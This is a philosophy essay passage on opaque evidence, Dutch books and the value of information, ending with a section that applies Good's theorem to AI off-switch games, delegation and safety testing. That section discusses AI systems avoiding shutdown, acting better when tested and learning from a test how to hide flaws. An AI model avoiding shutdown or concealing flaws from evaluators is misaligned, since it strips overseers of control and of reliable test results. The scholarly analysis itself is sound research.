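Williamson has a separate argument against transparency that doesn't use margins. In his example, an animal gets information through several senses and must search its memory to find out whether it has evidence for some claim. If nothing turns up within five minutes, it concludes that it has none. If it does have none, it isn't in a position to know that until the five minutes are up. This is a problem for Salow but not for Dorst, because the case violates negative access, which Dorst also rejects.

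Dorst needs positive access and, in prior frames, must also defend nesting against cases with several fallible sources, like the two paintings.

### Turning an expected loss into a certain one

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, although the person who takes them finds each one acceptable when it is offered. Dorst and colleagues prove that someone can make a "fixed-option" Dutch book against you exactly when Value fails. In this kind of Dutch book, you face one decision before you get the evidence and another afterwards, and you may decline to bet in each. The options are fixed because those in each decision have the same payoffs whatever your evidence turns out to be.

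In Das's coloured wall example, you are 0.8 confident that the wall is rusty. If you look, you will accept the gamble only if the wall isn't rusty, and you will then lose $450. Before you look, a bookmaker offers you insurance that costs $10 and pays $450 if the wall isn't rusty. The expected payout is $90, so you buy it. Then you look, and he offers you the gamble.

| If the wall is | from the insurance | from the gamble | total |
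|---|---|---|---|
| crimson | +$440 | −$450 | −$10 |
| rusty | −$10 | $0 (you decline) | −$10 |
| cardinal | +$440 | −$450 | −$10 |

The general construction works the same way. If Value fails, you expect some fixed option to do better than following your evidence. The bookmaker first sells you a bet that pays the difference between the two, minus a small fee. You expect to gain from the bet, but your later choice cancels everything except the fee. If Value holds, no such pair of decisions should lead you to expect a loss, even on average.

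In this example, a certain loss is no more damaging to an account of evidence than an expected one, because the insurance is a good deal. If you are going to look and act on your evidence anyway, you expect to lose $90 without insurance, but you lose only $10 with it. The theorem does show, however, that you can't forbid certain losses of this kind without also accepting Value, and therefore positive access.

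Dorst's side also cannot support the ban with the Dutch book arguments for conditionalization. Gallow notes in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* that the theorems behind those arguments assume that no two things you might learn are compatible, and he says that we cannot relax this assumption. Defenders of opaque evidence reject it.

Doubting the conclusion of a Dutch book argument also has a precedent. Bas van Fraassen argued that anyone who violates a Reflection principle is open to a Dutch book. Some philosophers found Reflection so implausible that they rejected this style of argument instead. In *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, Rescorla (2016) argues that violating Reflection doesn't lead to a sure loss once we understand "sure loss" properly.

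### When the price depends on your credence

Opaque evidence can lead to a loss even when Value holds, if the price of a bet varies with your credence. Dorst and colleagues report that Williamson showed this for expected losses in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). In *Externalism and exploitability* (2022), Das extends the result to sure losses.

We can show how this works with Salow's painted wall. Your credence in red is 0.5, and looking will raise it to 1 if the wall is red and leave it at 0.5 if the wall is white. Before you look, a bookmaker pays you 26 cents, and in return you agree to pay him 50 cents if the wall is red. After you look, he sells you a ticket that pays $1 if the wall is red. He charges one cent less than you then think the ticket is worth, so you pay 99 cents if the wall is red and 49 cents if it is white.

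| If the wall is | from the first ticket | from the second ticket | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | −24 cents | +1 cent | −23 cents |
| white | +26 cents | −49 cents | −23 cents |

Looking at this wall can't make any decision worse. By your credences at the time, you also expect to gain a cent from each ticket. Yet you are certain to lose 23 cents.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the second ticket is not a fixed option. Dorst and colleagues illustrate this with a ticket that pays $1 if some claim is true. You buy it for 60 cents if your credence in the claim is 0.61, and for 70 cents if your credence is 0.71. At 60 cents, you gain 40 cents if the claim is true and lose 60 if it is false. At 70 cents, you gain 30 or lose 70. For Value, an option is defined by what it pays in each possibility, so these purchases are different options, even though you get the same ticket.

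If the bookmaker had to fix the price of the second ticket on the painted wall in advance, he couldn't guarantee a profit. At 49 cents you would buy it whatever the colour, and you would be 27 cents ahead overall if the wall was red. At 99 cents you would buy it only if the wall was red, so if it was white you would keep the 26 cents from the first ticket.

The two sides draw different lessons from these results. In the abstract of a talk to the Jowett Society (2018), Das says that a plan for updating is immune to Dutch books if and only if it leaves you certain about exactly what evidence you have and does not permit inquiries guaranteed to make you more confident of some claim. By this standard, all opaque evidence leaves you open to exploitation, including the kinds that Dorst accepts. Das concludes that if our evidence can include facts about the world around us, people who plan to conditionalize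 can be open to Dutch books. He doubts that Dutch books can justify a plan for updating.

Dorst and his coauthors need to treat the two kinds of exploitation differently. If every Dutch book revealed irrationality, their argument would rule out opaque evidence altogether. They are inclined to think that Dutch books with varying prices don't reveal irrationality, but they say the issue needs more discussion.

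There is a good reason to treat them differently. The bookmaker has to know the colour of the wall or your credence about it to set the price of the second ticket, and when the wall is white you can't be sure of either. If you knew how he set the price and saw that it was 49 cents, you could infer that the wall was white and refuse to buy. If you instead had to accept or refuse without seeing the price, you would treat the offer as a single option that gains 1 cent if the wall is red and loses 49 cents if it is white. If the wall was white, this option would seem to be worth −24 cents, and you would decline. So he can exploit you only if you ignore how he sets his prices.

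In Ahmed and Salow's clock case, by contrast, the bookmaker offers the same two bets at the same prices wherever the hand is. You lose even though you know everything he knows. This gives Dorst's side a principled reason to take a loss with fixed options more seriously, but it isn't yet a reason to blame the account of evidence for that loss.

### What would settle the dispute

Further theorems about betting are unlikely to decide the matter, since both sides can accept the ones we have. It would be better to ask what we need a concept of evidence for. Williamson lists three tasks. Evidence rules out hypotheses inconsistent with it, it is what the best hypothesis explains, and it is what we condition on to find how probable a hypothesis is. None of these implies that you can expect to do better by acting on your evidence. The loss on the clock counts against Ahmed and Salow's description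 of the glance if we can show that whatever performs these tasks must also guide action, but not if a separate standard for good dispositions can guide action instead.

It would also help to settle, on grounds independent of the value of evidence, whether positive access is true. If the margin-for-error arguments fail, Dorst's side avoids its most serious problem and has only nesting left to defend. If they succeed, Value is false for anyone who identifies evidence with knowledge and has us conditionalize on it. Dorst could then keep Value only by separating evidence from knowledge, and he would still have to say what we learn from a glance. He could turn to the harmless version of the clock, on which a glance supports credences that fall off gradually and never reach zero. Experiments could measure how quickly people's accuracy in judging the position of a hand falls off with distance, but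 we would still need a theory of evidence to get from those results to what a glance supports.

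## What the results imply for gathering information about AI systems

Computer scientists have used reasoning like Good's to argue that a machine could have an incentive to let people switch it off. Philosophers have used Total Trust to work out when someone should let an AI system decide for her. Good's theorem also applies to people who test an AI system before deciding whether to use it.

### The off-switch game

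A machine with a fixed objective usually has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed removing this reason by making the machine uncertain about what people want. In the paper's model, a robot tries to maximize a person's utility but doesn't know the utility U that she would get from a certain action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide. If it is switched off, she gets 0.

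Suppose U, the value of the action, is 40 with probability 0.6 and −60 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 = 0, the same as switching off. If the robot defers and the person follows her own preferences, she will allow the action when it is worth 40 and switch the robot off when it is worth −60, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 40 = 24.

In general, deferring is worth the expected value of max(U, 0), while the better of the other two options is worth max(E(U), 0). The robot can't expect to lose by deferring, for the same reason as in Good's proof, and it expects to gain if it gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the reasoning "exactly analogous" to the theorem that information never has negative expected value.

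The robot gains only because the person's choice carries information about U. If she were just as likely to switch it off whether the action was good or bad, deferring would never be better than both other options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also accept that a robot should not always defer to someone who makes mistakes. In their example, a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

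The robot in the example above can tolerate many mistakes by the person. If she chooses wrongly with probability ε, whatever the value of U, deferring is worth 24 − 48ε, which is positive as long as she is wrong less than half the time. A more confident robot would tolerate far fewer mistakes.

### Neth's objection

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that the result depends on the same assumptions as Good's theorem, namely that the robot maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will conditionalize. But designers might want a robot that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes or uses ranges of probabilities, and such a robot may turn down free information. A robot might also reasonably doubt that it will conditionalize, because exact conditional probabilities can take too long to compute and any physical system can malfunction.

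In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth proves that any doubt about whether an agent will update by conditionalization, however small, makes free evidence harmful in some decision. The proof assumes that the agent's departures from conditionalization are not correlated with which act is best. Neth also mentions that Good's theorem can fail if the evidence doesn't form a partition, but doesn't work out what happens in the off-switch game in that case.

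Neth's other argument applies even if all of Good's assumptions hold. In the example, a robot, Rob, is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value from −10 to 90. So there is a 0.9 chance that Alice wants the hotel, and the booking is then worth 45 on average. There is a 0.1 chance that she doesn't, and it is then worth −5 on average. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking and doing what she says is worth 40.5 on average if her answer always reflects her preferences.

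But Rob might mishear Alice, or she might lie or deceive herself about what she wants. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, doing what she says is worth 40.5 − 41ε. This is less than 40 if ε is above about 1.2%, so Rob then does better to book without asking.

| Case | act at once | ask and obey, no errors | ask and obey, 2% errors | listen, then choose, 2% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| action worth 40 or −60 | 0 | 24 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
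| Rob and the hotel | 40 | 40.5 | 39.7 | 40 |

The last column shows why this is consistent with Good's theorem. Rob can't expect to lose by hearing Alice's answer if it can still choose either option afterwards. With 2% errors, it would book the hotel whatever she said. Deferring differs from learning because Rob can no longer book after she says no. In Ahmed and Salow's terms, obeying Alice is only one of four conditional acts Rob could base on her answer, and Conditionality guarantees only that the best of the four is at least as good as acting now.

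Neth shows that uncertainty about preferences does not guarantee deference. Rob's choice not to defer may look reasonable if the answer may be wrong and Rob has a reasonable prior, as Neth accepts. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly, and specifying the right prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard. Neth also sees no good reason to think that failures to defer would be extremely rare, although we can't tell from the argument how common they would be.

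*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a person and an AI system have different information. It finds that the system sometimes avoids shutdown even when it is trying to help a perfectly rational person. Giving the two more information or communication never lowers their expected shared payoff, but allowing limited communication can make the system defer less. So even when both want the same thing, knowing that information won't lower their expected payoff doesn't ensure that the person will keep control.

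### Letting an AI system decide

Dorst and colleagues proved that you should be willing to let someone who shares your values make any decision for you exactly when you totally trust her estimates. *Deference and Delegation*, a series on the online forum LessWrong, presents this idea informally. One of its posts, *Local Trust*, covers trust limited to certain questions. For example, you might let the weather service decide whether you take an umbrella, but not which shares you buy.

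If an expert is certain of her own expertise, totally trusting her about everything amounts to Reflection, so you would adopt her credences once you learned them. Dorst and colleagues point out that this fails if you totally trust her only about some questions. *Local Trust* gives the example of a weather forecaster.

| Her credence in rain | how often she has it | how likely rain then is |
|---|---|---|
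| 1 | 1/15 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1/3 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 2/5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1/5 | 0 |

Your credence in rain is 0.4. If you learn that hers is at least 0.75, yours rises to 0.75, as Total Trust requires. But if you learn that hers is exactly 0.75, yours rises only to 0.70, because you think she is slightly overconfident in that case.

You should still prefer letting her decide for you on any bet about rain to deciding without her forecast. Suppose a bet wins 28 cents if it rains and loses 72 cents if it doesn't. Without her forecast, you would decline it. She would accept it if her credence was 0.75 or 1. You expect to lose 2 cents when her credence is 0.75 and to win 28 cents when it is 1. The first case is five times as common, but letting her decide is still worth 1.2 cents on average. Hearing her forecast and deciding for yourself would be even better, because you would accept only when she was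 certain of rain, which is worth about 1.9 cents on average.

Your trust in her is limited because she is an expert on rain but not on how good her own forecasts are. If the same bet were void unless her credence was exactly 0.75, she would accept it and you would expect to lose, so you would not want her to decide for you.

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, apply Total Trust to AI systems whose values may differ from yours. They prove that if a system is certain of its own beliefs and values, and you would let it make every decision in a sufficiently rich range, then you would have to agree with its preferences if you learned its beliefs and values. They think people can rarely meet this condition in practice.

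Letting a system make only certain decisions requires much less agreement than letting it make all of them. Suppose your credence in rain is 0.5, and the system's is 0.6 if it will rain and 0.4 if it won't. You would do well to let it decide any simple bet about rain. But if you learned that its credence was 0.6, you would be certain of rain and would pay 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rained, while the system would refuse.

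Herrmann and colleagues also argue that it can be rational to delegate to a system with somewhat different values if it is better informed or has options that you lack. People use financial advisers for similar reasons, despite their fees. However, a system with more options may face different decisions, so you have to compare those with the decisions you would face yourself. The model treats both you and the system as expected utility maximizers, which Herrmann and colleagues concede is rarely accurate, especially for systems based on neural networks.

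### Testing an AI system

Suppose a company has to decide whether to release an AI system and can first run a free safety test. The test reports either "pass" or "fail", and it is sometimes wrong. The two results form a partition, like the tipster's forecasts about Red Rum. So if the other assumptions of Good's theorem hold, the evaluators can't expect to lose by running the test, even if its errors make it worth little. They don't need to know its error rates exactly, as long as they have credences about them.

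The evaluators do have to be certain that they will respond correctly to the result. Neth's example is Ann, who can watch the first toss of a coin of unknown bias before she bets on the second. If she conditionalizes, watching is worth a third of a dollar. But she might overreact to what she sees and accept a very risky bet with an expected loss of $2. If she thinks the chance of this is above 1/7, she should not watch. Neth suggests that people may similarly refuse medical tests because they or their doctors might read too much into the results. Evaluators who expect to read too much into a pass have the same reason to be cautious.

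Neth also notes that Good's argument doesn't work when you are deciding whether someone else should learn something before they make a choice. This matters if the evaluators report to a manager who decides on the release and may respond to the result differently than the evaluators would.

The guarantee also fails if the evaluators can't tell what they have learned from a test. This is unlikely if they rely only on a clearly reported result. It is more plausible if they also rely on impressions from reading the system's answers, since they may not be able to say exactly which possibilities those impressions rule out.

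The two paintings can illustrate the problem for safety checks, though the example doesn't describe any real test. Suppose each of two checks looks for a different flaw, and the evaluators can recognize the absence of a flaw but not its presence, just as you could recognize a real painting but not a fake. If releasing the system gains 55 units when it has neither flaw and loses 45 otherwise, the earlier figures apply. The evaluators lose 8.75 units on average by running both checks, but gain 2.5 by running only one. If each check reliably reported "pass" or "fail" and the evaluators relied on the reports, running both would gain them 13.75 on average.

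Testing can also fail to be free in Good's sense, because it may change the behaviour that matters. If a system behaves better during a test than it will after release, but the test does not change its later behaviour, the test is still free and only less informative. In the extreme case, the system passes whether or not it has a flaw. The result is worthless, but it does no harm to evaluators who know this and ignore it.

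The guarantee does not hold if testing changes what the system will do after release, for example because the system learns from the test how to hide a flaw. The test then resembles Costello's check on the match. London and Mohseni cite a related 1971 result by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who showed that other people's responses to information gathering can reduce welfare.

People disagree about how often current AI models recognize that they are being tested. *Eval Awareness vs. Eval Paranoia* (2026), written by someone who builds alignment tests full time, argues that the most advanced models are not very aware of being tested, and that people sometimes mistake other behaviour for consistent awareness.

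Information can still be worth gathering without a guarantee that it will help. Ann should still watch the first toss if she thinks the chance of overreacting is below 1/7. The two opaque safety checks are harmful only for some decisions. As with the more expensive bets on the paintings, running both would help if a bad release did more harm than a good release did good. Before evaluators turn down a free test because their evidence might be opaque, they need a reason to think that it would mislead them in the decision they face.
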